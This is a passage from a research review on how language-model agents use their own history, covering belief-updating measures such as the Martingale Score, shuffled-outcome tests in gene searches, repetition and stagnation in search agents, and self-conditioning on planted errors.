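| Rational | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Trusts only the latest result | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Ignores bad news | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Only the rational agent's average stays at 0.80. The Martingale Score, M, summarises this pattern over many beliefs by fitting a straight line:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

A rational agent has an M of zero. The agent that trusts only the latest result lowers its belief by 0.19 on average when it starts at 0.80 and, by symmetry, raises it by 0.19 when it starts at 0.20. Its M is the slope between these two points, (−0.19 − 0.19) / (0.80 − 0.20), or about −0.64. A negative M indicates overreaction, because strong beliefs tend to weaken and weak ones to strengthen. An agent that dismisses whatever contradicts its current view has an M of about +0.32 for the same two starting beliefs, and this positive value indicates entrenchment.

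The excess-movement test compares how far an agent's beliefs move with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For a rational agent, the average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty, and in this example both are 0.085. The agent that trusts only the latest result has an average movement of 0.23 but ends up exactly as uncertain as it began, so its excess movement is 0.23. A positive figure again indicates overreaction.

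### Correcting for measurement noise

Researchers can't observe an agent's beliefs directly, so Akke and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read each reasoning trace and estimate how likely the agent thought each ingredient or setting was to be part of the best recipe. Errors in these estimates can make a rational agent look as if it overreacts. Suppose the agent's belief stays at 0.60, but GPT-5-mini estimates it as 0.70 in one round and 0.60 in the next. The belief appears to have fallen from a high value, as it would after an overreaction.

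For a rational agent, random error turns a true score of zero into

−(noise variance) / (variance of true beliefs + noise variance)

If the true beliefs have a variance of 0.04 and the errors have a variance of 0.01, the score is −0.20. Akke and colleagues corrected this by calculating the slope with the previous round's estimate instead of the current one. An error in the current estimate affects both the measured current belief and the apparent change that follows, but the error in the previous estimate affects neither. For the other test, they estimated how much movement the noise had added and subtracted it.

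In a check on a simulated rational agent, the two corrections changed its Martingale Score from −0.035 to +0.002 and its excess movement from +0.024 to −0.001. Both corrected figures were indistinguishable from zero.

Even after the corrections, the language models overreacted in every round and at all three levels of background information. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as in a typical later round. These tests left out one dataset, on mixtures of metals, because the judge couldn't estimate beliefs about it with confidence.

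The corrections assume that the judge's errors are independent from one round to the next. If a misreading partly carries over, some of the bias towards overreaction remains. Akke and colleagues therefore also estimated beliefs from the experiments the models chose, and got the same result. With that method, though, a model that deliberately switches to an untested ligand may look as if it has changed its mind about which ligand is best.

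Overreaction to early results could help explain why agents stay close to what they have already tried. If one of the first five recipes does well and the model reads too much into it, the next few rounds may go to close variants of that recipe. A lucky early result could then influence which recipes the model tries for the rest of the campaign, an effect known as path dependence. Performance varied more between repeated runs of the same condition than between datasets or models. But the researchers didn't trace these differences to the first results, and they also shuffled the order of the options between runs, which may have contributed to the variation.

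### Why another study found entrenchment

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure of the same name and reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. A judge model estimated each model's belief at successive steps of its reasoning. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 scores were positive, which indicates entrenchment.

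The average score was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for debates about values. A score of 0.037 means that, at each step, a belief of 80% shifts upward by about 2 percentage points more than a belief of 20%. With a score of 0.103, the difference is about 6 points. These shifts can add up over a long chain of reasoning. Prompting the models to think critically barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 with none. In forecasting, predictions tended to be less accurate in set-ups with scores further from zero.

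He and colleagues didn't correct for measurement noise, but noise can't explain their result, because it makes scores more negative. The more likely explanation is that the two groups studied different situations. He and colleagues measured how beliefs changed while a model reasoned without new outside evidence, whereas Akke and colleagues measured how they changed after a round of experiments produced new results.

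A model could therefore become more committed to a view as it reasons, then revise that view too much when a new result arrives. Gemma 3 12B made two similar errors in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, where it held on to an answer it could see but gave too much weight to advice against it. The two studies of beliefs used different models and tasks, so a direct test would have to measure both changes in the same model.

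An agent that overreacts on average can still be entrenched in particular cases. In the dataset with 1,728 recipes, the best ligand is an obscure one called CgMe-PPh, and GPT-5.4's background knowledge kept it away from that ligand for most of the campaign when it could see the real names. It used CgMe-PPh in only 5.6% of its experiments with the names visible, compared with 48.5% when the chemistry was hidden. With the names visible, it used X-Phos, a much better-known ligand, 63.3% of the time. It sometimes described CgMe-PPh as promising to explore and then did not test it.

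### Shuffling the outcomes

Another way to test whether an agent learns from its history is to give it false results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, had models search for "hits", which are genes that affect a cell in a particular way when switched off. The models tested 128 genes in each of five rounds, on five datasets with more than 18,000 genes each. In one version the models saw the true outcomes, and in the other they saw outcomes shuffled among the genes. The table shows the average number of hits across the five datasets.

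| Model | True outcomes | Shuffled outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

The models did no better when they were given the true outcomes. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models chose genes using prior knowledge and did not learn from the experiments.

Akke and colleagues suggest another explanation. Shuffling changes the outcomes but leaves the same genes in the list, so a model that stays close to the listed genes may search in much the same way. The history would still matter, but a gene's presence would matter more than its result. This is possible, but it fits poorly with their own finding that models overreact to results, since such models should behave quite differently when most of their apparent successes are false. The older models in Gupta and colleagues' test may simply have worked differently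 from the newer ones.

Tests on newer models support that explanation. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar search through about 8,000 genes, with ten rounds of 100 genes each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found an average of 29.3 hits when shown true outcomes, 18.4 when shown shuffled outcomes and 20.4 when shown none. Random choice found 11.0.

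Sonnet 4.6 used the outcomes, since shuffling them removed its whole advantage. On the three hardest versions of the task, it found between 26% and 41% fewer hits with shuffled outcomes than with none, because it pursued false leads. The prompt made learning easier, though, because it listed the most common opening letters in the names of successful genes, and related genes often have similar names.

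Staying close to earlier successes was a good strategy here. When Sonnet 4.6 found a hit in a group of proteins that work together, it then tested the other members, and many of these were hits too. The same strategy could waste experiments in a search where the remaining hits are unrelated to the first ones.

The earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 21.8 hits with true outcomes and 20.1 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. When it had outcomes, about 45% of the genes it proposed were real but missing from the list of available genes, and the program replaced them with randomly chosen ones. A model with this problem might learn from its results but be unable to act on what it learned. Wainrib and colleagues suggest that Gupta and colleagues may have seen no learning because they used weaker models, but Sonnet 4.6 improved in several ways at once, so they can't tell which improvement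 made the difference.

In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (September 2026) hid the outcomes of earlier experiments but kept the list of tested genes. Performance fell in every language model they tested, across several model families. Hiding outcomes is a gentler test than shuffling them, because missing outcomes can't mislead a model. The drop in performance is evidence against the idea that only the list of earlier trials matters.

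A shuffling test in *FGSS-BO* (2026) found no clear difference in final results. This is weak evidence either way, because the test included only six pairs of runs and shuffled the outcomes for only one part of the system, while other parts still used the true ones.

Edwards and colleagues found that a small model trained on past gene experiments learned considerably more from outcomes than language models did. The small model did poorly at the start, when it had no results to learn from, whereas language models could already draw on their knowledge of biology. The researchers therefore let a language model choose the genes for the first three rounds and the small model choose them for the remaining seven. This combination found 5.67 times as many hits as random choice and did better than either kind of model alone.

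## Do search agents notice when they are covering the same ground?

An agent that searches for documents can waste a search by nearly repeating an earlier one, much as an agent that runs experiments can waste a trial on a near-copy of an earlier recipe. Research agents often keep searching long after they have stopped finding anything new. This doesn't prove that they fail to notice, because an agent that hasn't found the answer has a good reason to keep looking, and many repeated results in real searches come from the search engine. However, one small model did get worse at recognising repeats as its history grew.

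### Recognising a repeat after hundreds of steps

In De Lima and Yang's simulated interviews, a model only had to compare a candidate with a few earlier views on the same topic. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested recognition over a much longer history by having Qwen3 8B keep a ledger for 400 steps. At each step, the model received a record with a four-character code, two numbers and a random string. It had to reply with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and the string. If the code had appeared before, it had to mark the record as a duplicate instead. The model answered without reasoning first, and its replies, including any mistakes, stayed in the history.

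Over 20 runs, the model made about nine times as many recognition errors in the last 200 steps as in the first 200.

| Error | First 200 steps | Last 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a repeat from 5 or 40 steps earlier | 7 of 120 | 4 of 100 |
| Missed a repeat from 150 steps earlier | none to miss | 20 of 80 |
| Missed a repeat from 300 steps earlier | none to miss | 8 of 80 |
| Called a new record a repeat | 1 of 3,860 | 39 of 3,740 |

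The model's extra errors came from distant repeats, which could only occur late in a run, and from new codes that it wrongly marked as old. It did not get worse at spotting recent repeats. It missed more repeats at a distance of 150 steps than at 300, so distance alone doesn't explain the misses.

A search agent that misses a repeat wastes a search, but one that mistakes something new for a repeat may skip a document it has never read. In the last 200 steps, about one in seven of the records that Qwen marked as duplicates was new.

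Serval also tried showing the model a list of the codes it had already seen before each new record. On one of the two test machines, this cut recognition errors to about a quarter of their usual rate. But the model now lost count of the records in all 20 runs, although it had made no counting errors in 8,000 steps without the list.

The content of the list probably didn't cause the errors, because a block of irrelevant text and made-up codes also led to counting errors in all 20 runs. In a shorter test, a list of codes that never appeared in the ledger did so in 19 of 20. The model seems to have relied on the last number it had written. When Serval added 10 to that number in the history, the model continued from the wrong total in every run. Stating the correct count before each message prevented counting errors, even with the irrelevant text present. A developer who adds a list of past searches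 to an agent's prompt should therefore check that it doesn't disrupt something else the agent has to track.

Larger Qwen3 models were better at recognising repeats. After step 173, the 8B model made at least one recognition error in every run, while the 14B model made none in 14 of 20 runs and the 32B model made none in 18. Serval tested no other model family and no model that reasons before answering.

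The ledger was also easier than a real search because a repeated code was identical to the original, whereas a repeated search may use different words. The rules also included an instruction to look for duplicates, which many agents' prompts lack. Without such an instruction, even the models that could recognise repeats in De Lima and Yang's interviews did little to avoid them.

### When searches stop finding anything new

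*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg and colleagues, 2026) tracked the searches of seven research agents on three sets of questions for which people had already identified relevant documents. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 difficult factual questions and about 100,000 documents, NeuCLIR has 74 topics and about 10 million documents, and LegalSearch has 100 legal questions. Each search returned five documents.

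The researchers measured progress in two ways. Intermediate recall is the share of relevant documents the agent has found so far. Document novelty is the share of the latest search's results that no earlier search had returned. Suppose a question has four relevant documents, A to D, and the agent searches four times.

| Search | Relevant documents returned | Other documents returned | Recall so far | Novelty |
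|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 3 new | 2/4 = 0.50 | 5/5 = 1.0 |
| 2 | A, C | 2 new, 1 seen | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| 3 | A, B | 1 new, 2 seen | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| 4 | none | 5 new | 3/4 = 0.75 | 5/5 = 1.0 |

Search 3 mostly covers old ground. Search 4 covers new ground but finds nothing useful, so high novelty is not the same as progress.

On all three sets of questions, the agents' recall rose quickly and then levelled off. Over the first 20 steps, their searches returned fewer and fewer new documents, and eventually no new relevant ones.

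Soudani and colleagues also asked the agents for an answer at each step on BrowseComp-Plus, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question didn't affect the search. Four of the seven agents were nearly as accurate after several steps as at the end. GLM-4.7 Flash and Tongyi DeepResearch kept improving gradually, and AgentCPM-Explore tended to stop once it had the right answer.

Soudani and colleagues conclude that agents are often unaware of what they have already gathered. The levelling off alone isn't enough evidence for this, because even a perfect searcher would find fewer new relevant documents over time. A question in BrowseComp-Plus has about six relevant documents on average, so an agent that finds four early has only about two left to find.

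### A controller that watches for stagnation

A better test is whether agents improve when another component keeps track of the search for them. Soudani and colleagues built a controller to do this. After each search, it measures how new the results are, how much the query differs from the previous one, and how close the query is to the original question. On BrowseComp-Plus, it also tracks how many of the question's conditions the evidence satisfies, counting a partly satisfied condition as half.

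Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads these figures and chooses one of three actions:

- **Continue:** the agent carries on as before.
- **Intervene:** a separate prompt asks Claude why the search is stuck and has it write a very different query.
- **Stop:** the agent has to answer from what it has found.

In one case, Tongyi DeepResearch was trying to identify an actress who was imprisoned after producing a play with her husband in the early 1970s. Without the controller, it spent 89 steps on generic searches about actresses prosecuted over a play and never gave an answer. With the controller, Claude looked for countries with political repression in that period. A query about Turkey failed, but one about the Greek military junta returned five key documents, and the agent answered correctly after 13 steps.

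The table shows the results on BrowseComp-Plus without and with the controller.

| Agent | Average searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-Report | 14.4 → 18.2 | 11.7% → 12.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3 → 27.0 | 23.0% → 26.4% |
| AgentCPM-Explore | 29.6 → 21.7 | 30.5% → 29.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 50.3 → 36.8 | 32.0% → 34.9% |
| ReAct with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.3 → 25.4 | 35.7% → 39.1% |
| WebWeaver with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0 → 50.7 | 47.8% → 51.3% |
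| Tongyi DeepResearch | 77.8 → 33.6 | 37.9% → 47.9% |

On average, the controller saved 14 searches per question and raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. Excluding Tongyi DeepResearch, the averages are about 9 searches and 2 points.

Some of the weaker agents may have improved because a stronger Claude model wrote queries for them. That can't fully explain the gains, since WebWeaver already ran on the same model and still gained 3.5 points. Its history contained enough information to work out that the search had stalled, but it did better when a separate prompt drew attention to this.

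Document novelty was the controller's most useful signal. When the researchers removed it, the controller stopped GLM-4.7 Flash after about 15 searches instead of 37, and the agent's recall fell from 59.2% to 45.1%. The difference between consecutive queries was the worst predictor of whether a search would find a new relevant document. An agent that judges its progress by how much its queries change could therefore overestimate how much new material it is finding.

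The controller also sometimes ended a search too early or let one run too long. In one run, the agent had found the film it was looking for, *Lipstick*, and was making a last check. The check returned documents it had already seen, so the controller ended the search, and the agent's final answer did not name the film. In another run, the controller let the agent spend about 30 extra steps trying to find out where a director had gone to university, which no document in the collection mentioned. In 35% of the BrowseComp-Plus searches that the controller stopped, the agent ended up with more relevant documents than it found without the controller, and in 18% it ended up with fewer.

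*Harness-Search* (2026) describes a system with the opposite safeguard, an auditor that can reject an agent's decision to stop. In 1,277 rejections, the agent had already retrieved every document that directly supported the answer. In the other 1,667, at least one was missing, and more searching recovered a missing document in only 347, or about a fifth. So an agent may try to stop before it has enough evidence, but searching further often doesn't help.

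### Evidence never found and evidence misused

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, distinguished failures to find evidence from failures to use it in six agents that used the same search engine on BrowseComp-Plus. "Gold" documents contain what an agent needs to work out the answer. A wrong answer counts as a retrieval gap if the agent found no gold document, and as a utilization gap if it found at least one.

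Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of errors for five of the agents and 48% for Kimi K2.6. Not every utilization gap is a failure of reasoning, because the agent may have found only some of the gold documents it needed, as happened in 43% of gpt-oss-120b's utilization gaps. Some answers marked wrong may also have been correct but badly formatted.

When a search stalls, an agent with a retrieval gap needs a new line of search, while one with a utilization gap should go back over what it has already found.

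*Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) also found many failures of the second kind. It tested 25 models on 200 questions in a restricted version of Wikipedia. GPT-5 had enough information to answer 79.0% of the questions, counting what it already knew, but answered only 50.5% correctly. In about a third of the cases where it had enough information, it failed but could answer from clean evidence, so the study attributes these failures to irrelevant pages and failed searches in the history. A long, unproductive search may therefore make useful evidence harder to use.

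### Do better agents repeat themselves less?

In Liu and Zhu's comparison, the most accurate agent searched the least. They counted a query as a repeat if it used nearly the same words as the previous one.

| Agent | Accuracy | Median searches | Repeated queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 33 | 5.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 30 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 55.2% | 19 | 0.4% |
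| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 0.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 0.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 0.0% |

More accurate agents tended to repeat fewer queries (rank correlation −0.83), but the comparison covers only six agents. Even gpt-oss-120b repeated just one query in 20, which is too few to explain why its accuracy was 36 points below GLM's. On the same question, agents that repeated themselves more were slightly less likely to find a gold document, but this link was no longer statistically significant after accounting for general differences between the agents. Repeating queries may therefore not be what makes an agent less accurate.

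Finding the evidence mattered far more. On the 366 questions where some agents found a gold document and others did not, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

Between 77% and 94% of searches added no new relevant document, depending on the agent. This sounds like evidence of agents going in circles, but most of these searches weren't returning to evidence they already had. Only 20% to 29% of all searches returned relevant documents that the agent had seen before and no new ones. Another 50% to 70% returned no relevant documents at all. (Some of these may have returned the same irrelevant documents as before, which Liu and Zhu did not count.)

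Searches that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones, although the last new relevant document arrived only slightly later. Liu and Zhu call the extra searching "rational continuation under failed retrieval", meaning that the agent keeps looking because it doesn't have the answer. This explanation is more charitable than the one from Soudani and colleagues, that agents lack awareness, and it fits many of the failures better. Between 48% and 64% of the unsuccessful runs never found a gold document, so those agents had good reason to continue, though they could have looked in better places.

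Two of the questions show that an agent can keep trying new searches without making progress, which counting repeated queries can miss. In one, Kimi K2.6 had to identify the author of an article. It made 90 searches and took a new angle 54 times, guessing at different details of the question, but never found the author.

The other question asked for a state bird, and one clue was that the state bordered a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 inferred that the state could be outside the United States and settled on Uttarakhand in India. It then explained away the clues that didn't fit and answered with the Himalayan monal. The correct answer was Idaho's mountain bluebird, which Kimi K2.6 found by checking one state after another. GLM had anchored on an early interpretation, so different queries would not have helped as long as they all relied on that interpretation.

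### How often agents repeat themselves

Estimates of repetition depend heavily on what counts as a repeat. In *MEMTRACK*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had agents answer questions about 47 simulated software projects whose information was spread across chat messages, tickets and code. A language model judged a tool call redundant if an earlier call had returned the same information or more. By this standard, about 21% of GPT-5's calls and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were redundant.

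The agents often repeated a call after a gap of three or more turns. GPT-5 opened the same ticket on its 8th and 25th calls in one run, and listed all the chat messages on its 11th and 23rd calls in another. Agents also listed every ticket and then requested the same list with a limit of 100, or read the last 50 messages in a channel and then the last 100. Deshpande and colleagues gave the agents separate memory tools, but these did not reduce repetition. The agents generally looked things up again instead.

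*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a broader standard. A language model reviewed 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a set of questions that can require web searches, files and code. The reviewing model judged that 68.0% of the tool calls could be removed, or merged with a neighbouring call, without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer.

Ye and colleagues sorted the problems into three types. The percentages below cover the 183 runs with at least one removable call, and a run can have more than one type of problem.

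| Problem | Runs affected | Wrong answers in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that added no useful information | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Calls that repeated an earlier call | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Useful clues that the agent ignored | 41.5% | 73.7% |

In separate tests of the 9B model, 17.6% of runs ended in a loop of at least three near-identical calls in a row, often continuing until the agent reached its limit of 20 calls. Repetition was correlated with wrong answers. It may have caused them, but an agent that can't solve a problem also has more time to repeat itself.

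In one run, the 9B model both repeated itself and ignored a clue. The agent needed economic data by country, and six of its searches returned a link to a World Bank table with the right figures, but it never opened the link. Only five of its 20 calls advanced the task, and it ran out of calls without answering. The agent needed to recognise both that the link had appeared before and that it hadn't used it.

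The largest body of evidence comes from outside controlled tests. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) studied 14.44 million requests that agents sent to a research search service between June and December 2025. For sessions of two to ten queries, they used a language model to classify how each query differed from the one before it. About 32% of these queries were near-duplicates of the previous one, and the results of those pairs overlapped by 78% on average, compared with 7% when the agent moved to another aspect of the topic.

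Repetition was more common in sessions where agents looked for facts (34%) than in those that required analysis (18%). In the fact-finding sessions, it reached 43% by the ninth step. Agents that found an answer quickly had already stopped, so the later steps contain more of the searches that were going badly. This could explain the rise even if individual agents didn't become more repetitive.

The logs also don't identify the agents, so Ning and colleagues had to reconstruct the sessions by grouping queries from the same internet address that were close in time and meaning. If someone ran several copies of an agent on the same question at once, the copies' queries could end up in one session and look like one agent repeating itself. This is a real possibility, since all 14.44 million requests came from 558 addresses.

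The four sets of results are not as contradictory as they look, because each uses a different definition.

| Study | What counts as repetition or waste | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Zhu | Query with nearly the same words as the last one | 0–5% of query changes |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Call whose information an earlier call had already returned | 21–24% of calls |
| Ning and colleagues | Query that is a near-duplicate of the last one | 32% of query changes |
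| Ye and colleagues | Call that could be removed or merged without losing needed evidence | 68% of calls |

The first three figures measure repetition, while the last also includes searches that were new but turned out to be useless. Ye and colleagues' judge could see how each run ended, but the agent had to choose each call before seeing its result, so a call that proved removable may have had a high expected value when the agent made it.

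### Repeats that come from the search engine

A search engine normally treats each query separately and keeps no record of what the agent has read, so a document that strongly matches a topic can come up for many different queries about it.

*ITER* (2026) reports how many new documents Tongyi DeepResearch found in 26,482 searches, in which each query returned ten documents. All ten were new on the first query, but the average fell to 7.6 on the second, 6.6 on the third and 3.9 from the eighth onwards. The agent reworded its queries, but they stayed fairly close in meaning. Consecutive queries had an average similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.24 for queries from unrelated searches.

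Some similarity between queries is necessary because they are all meant to help answer the same question. Nobody has measured how many repeated documents a set of well-chosen queries would return, so there is no baseline for judging whether 3.9 new documents out of ten is bad. *ITER* recommends that the search engine use the agent's earlier queries to put new evidence first, which would reduce repeats without changing the agent.

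Searches don't seem to stall mainly because the document collection is small, though a small collection could also cause repetition. Soudani and colleagues saw the same pattern in NeuCLIR's 10 million documents as in BrowseComp-Plus's 100,000. Liu and Zhu also tested four agents on 200 questions using the live web. Accuracy again depended on whether an agent found enough evidence, and had little to do with how many searches it made.

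Even with their results combined, Soudani and colleagues' seven agents missed about 20% of the relevant documents in BrowseComp-Plus, 35% in LegalSearch and 40% in NeuCLIR. The search engine may rank these documents too low for any reasonable query, or the agents may all have overlooked the same lines of inquiry.

The agent's queries matter too. Liu and Zhu's agents all used the same search engine, yet they found between 52.0% and 78.7% of the gold documents. The weaker agents didn't necessarily lose track of their history. They may have known less about the subject and so had fewer ideas about where to look.

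*Harness-Search* has more direct evidence about the agents' choices. In several of the systems it tested, later queries increasingly returned to the words of the first query. The agents wrote these queries, so the search engine can't have directly caused the repetition.

Ning and colleagues found that 54% of the new words in agents' queries had already appeared in documents retrieved earlier in the session. If the first search brings up documents about one theory, the agent may take its next search terms from them, and those terms may bring back the same documents. This would be path dependence involving both the agent and the search engine. The overlap in words is consistent with such a loop but doesn't prove it, because an agent might have chosen the same words without seeing those documents.

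### When going back is useful

Repeating a step can be useful. In a real office, an agent that checks its messages twice may find new ones. Rereading a document can help if the agent now has a different question about it. Even an identical copy may help by putting the information right before the agent's next decision, much as Serval's repeated reminder kept the count correct. Deshpande and colleagues did not test whether the repeated calls in their study helped in this way.

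Checking a finding can look like repetition too. On one GAIA question about a clinical trial, Qwen3.5 27B found the trial with its first search and opened the page with its second call. It then made 13 more calls, many of them repeat searches for the trial number. Ye and colleagues trained a version with a low-effort and a high-effort mode. The low-effort mode answered after three calls, while the high-effort mode made seven, using the extra four to check the trial number and the figure it had found. All three answers were correct, so the checks made no difference here, but that was clear only afterwards.

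Across all the GAIA questions, the high-effort mode, which made more calls, was more accurate than the low-effort mode for the 9B model (43.8% compared with 39.8%) but less accurate for the 27B model (54.7% compared with 57.4%). Both modes used far fewer calls than the original models, which scored 40.2% (9B) and 51.3% (27B), so much of the original searching was probably unnecessary.

A check is most valuable when it could reveal an error. Searching again for the same page is unlikely to reveal one, but searching for an independent source might. A judge whose only criterion is whether the agent already had the answer would label both searches redundant.

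### Isolating the agent's own judgment

To test whether an agent notices repetition, researchers could pause it partway through a search and have it score the same four queries with and without its history, as in De Lima and Yang's interviews. One query would repeat an earlier one exactly, another would reword an earlier one, a third would check a finding against an independent source, and the fourth would explore a neglected part of the question. If the agent notices repetition, the scores of the two repeats should fall most when its history is included. The researchers could also ask it which queries were repeats.

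To measure the search engine's contribution, researchers could continue each run twice, once with the normal engine and once with an engine that leaves out documents the agent has already seen. If the same queries now bring up relevant new documents, the normal engine was ranking them below the old ones. If the agent still finds nothing and keeps writing similar queries, its own choices are more likely to be the problem.

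A further test could show whether an agent keeps searching because it doesn't recognize what it has found or because it has good reason to continue. Researchers would give the agent two histories of the same length, only one of which contains a document that settles the question. An agent that understands what it has found should stop sooner when that document is present. Soudani and colleagues came close to this test by asking for an answer at every step, but a correct answer at step eight may have been a guess. An agent that is only 60% sure of a correct answer may be right to search again.

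## Why does a model's past output shape its next output?

Agents may repeat searches and stay close to earlier experiments partly because training on text rewards a language model for continuing its patterns, and an agent's history is full of the agent's own patterns. When researchers planted mistakes in models' histories, many models made more mistakes afterwards. Other researchers have traced anchoring to connections inside small models. But very little of this work measures how a model values new information.

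### Continuing a pattern

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. When the model writes, it gives every possible token a probability. A program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model's input therefore includes its own earlier output, along with text from the user and any tools.

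The model uses earlier text through attention. For each token, an attention "head" assigns weights to the earlier tokens and combines information from them according to those weights. A model has hundreds of heads or more, arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the previous one. When the interviewing agent is about to rate an answer, some heads may give a large weight to the "4 out of 10" the agent wrote after the previous answer.

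Good prediction requires picking up patterns. Given "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a model can continue with "maison" without a request for French. This ability is called in-context learning, and it lets people teach a model a task with a few examples. It becomes a problem when the examples are the model's own mistakes. The next sum on a worksheet is more likely to be wrong if the previous five were wrong than if they were right, so a model that only predicts the rest of the worksheet should assign a higher probability to another error.

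Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, suggest a link between in-context learning and repeated errors. They also accidentally found a clear case of pattern-copying. They told Gemma 3 models to reason step by step but left the reasoning out of the earlier turns, and after a few turns the models stopped reasoning.

Pattern-copying can't explain every effect of a model's past output. In Li and Ding's experiment, the judges of research proposals were less likely to accept a proposal right after accepting another, whereas copying would have made them more likely to accept it.

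### Planting errors in the history

Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more errors when its history contains its own earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues tested for it by having models keep a running total. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, added its number to the total and wrote the result. The main tests used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without reasoning first.

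Long runs would fail even without self-conditioning. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, its chance of getting t steps right in a row is pᵗ. At 99% per step, that chance drops below half after 69 steps. The researchers therefore also measured each turn's accuracy separately, counting a turn as correct if the model properly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the model had written 57 instead of 55 and the next number was 10, 67 counted as correct. This accuracy would stay level if the error rate were constant, but it fell as the runs went on.

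The fall in accuracy could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them was wrong. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so length had some effect. The more errors they planted, the further accuracy fell. They show the results in graphs without exact figures, but the design is strong because the histories had the same number of turns and differed in how many answers were wrong.

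Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer, but they were no better at handling errors in it. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at continuing whatever their context contains, including mistakes.

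Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete tasks instead of continuing text. The program also removed their earlier reasoning from the history, which may have made them treat each turn more independently. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

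Writing out the steps may not be enough by itself to stop past errors from affecting a model's next output. Gemma 3 models that reasoned only because the prompt told them to were still affected by errors planted in their histories. This comparison is harder to interpret because those histories also had to include artificial reasoning, and the errors could be in that reasoning as well as in the answers.

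Gemma 3 12B also stayed accurate for longer when it saw only its most recent turns, and smaller windows worked better. This works for a running total because the model needs only the last total and the new word. But a model interviewing an applicant with the same window would no longer have the applicant's first answers and might ask for them again.

Asking the models to recheck their totals worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

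Sinha and colleagues also reviewed descriptions of agents' failed runs on more realistic tasks. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the simulated shopping site WebShop and 48% on the household tasks in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the results from planting errors. The researchers searched for descriptions of agents repeating their mistakes, but an agent can repeat a mistake simply because the task is too hard for it.

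### Wrong drafts can mislead reasoning models

Reasoning doesn't always protect a model from errors in its context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science and code, together with one or two wrong solutions. The researchers told the models to check each of these solutions before writing a new one. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. The table shows results for five of the models on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, with 16 attempts per problem.

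| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The strongest models lost the least accuracy. On two of the three other contests, one wrong draft changed GPT-5's accuracy by about a percentage point or less. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer the best models available, so the effect may be even smaller in the best current models.

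The drafts also influenced how the models solved problems. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Cheng and colleagues represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without one.

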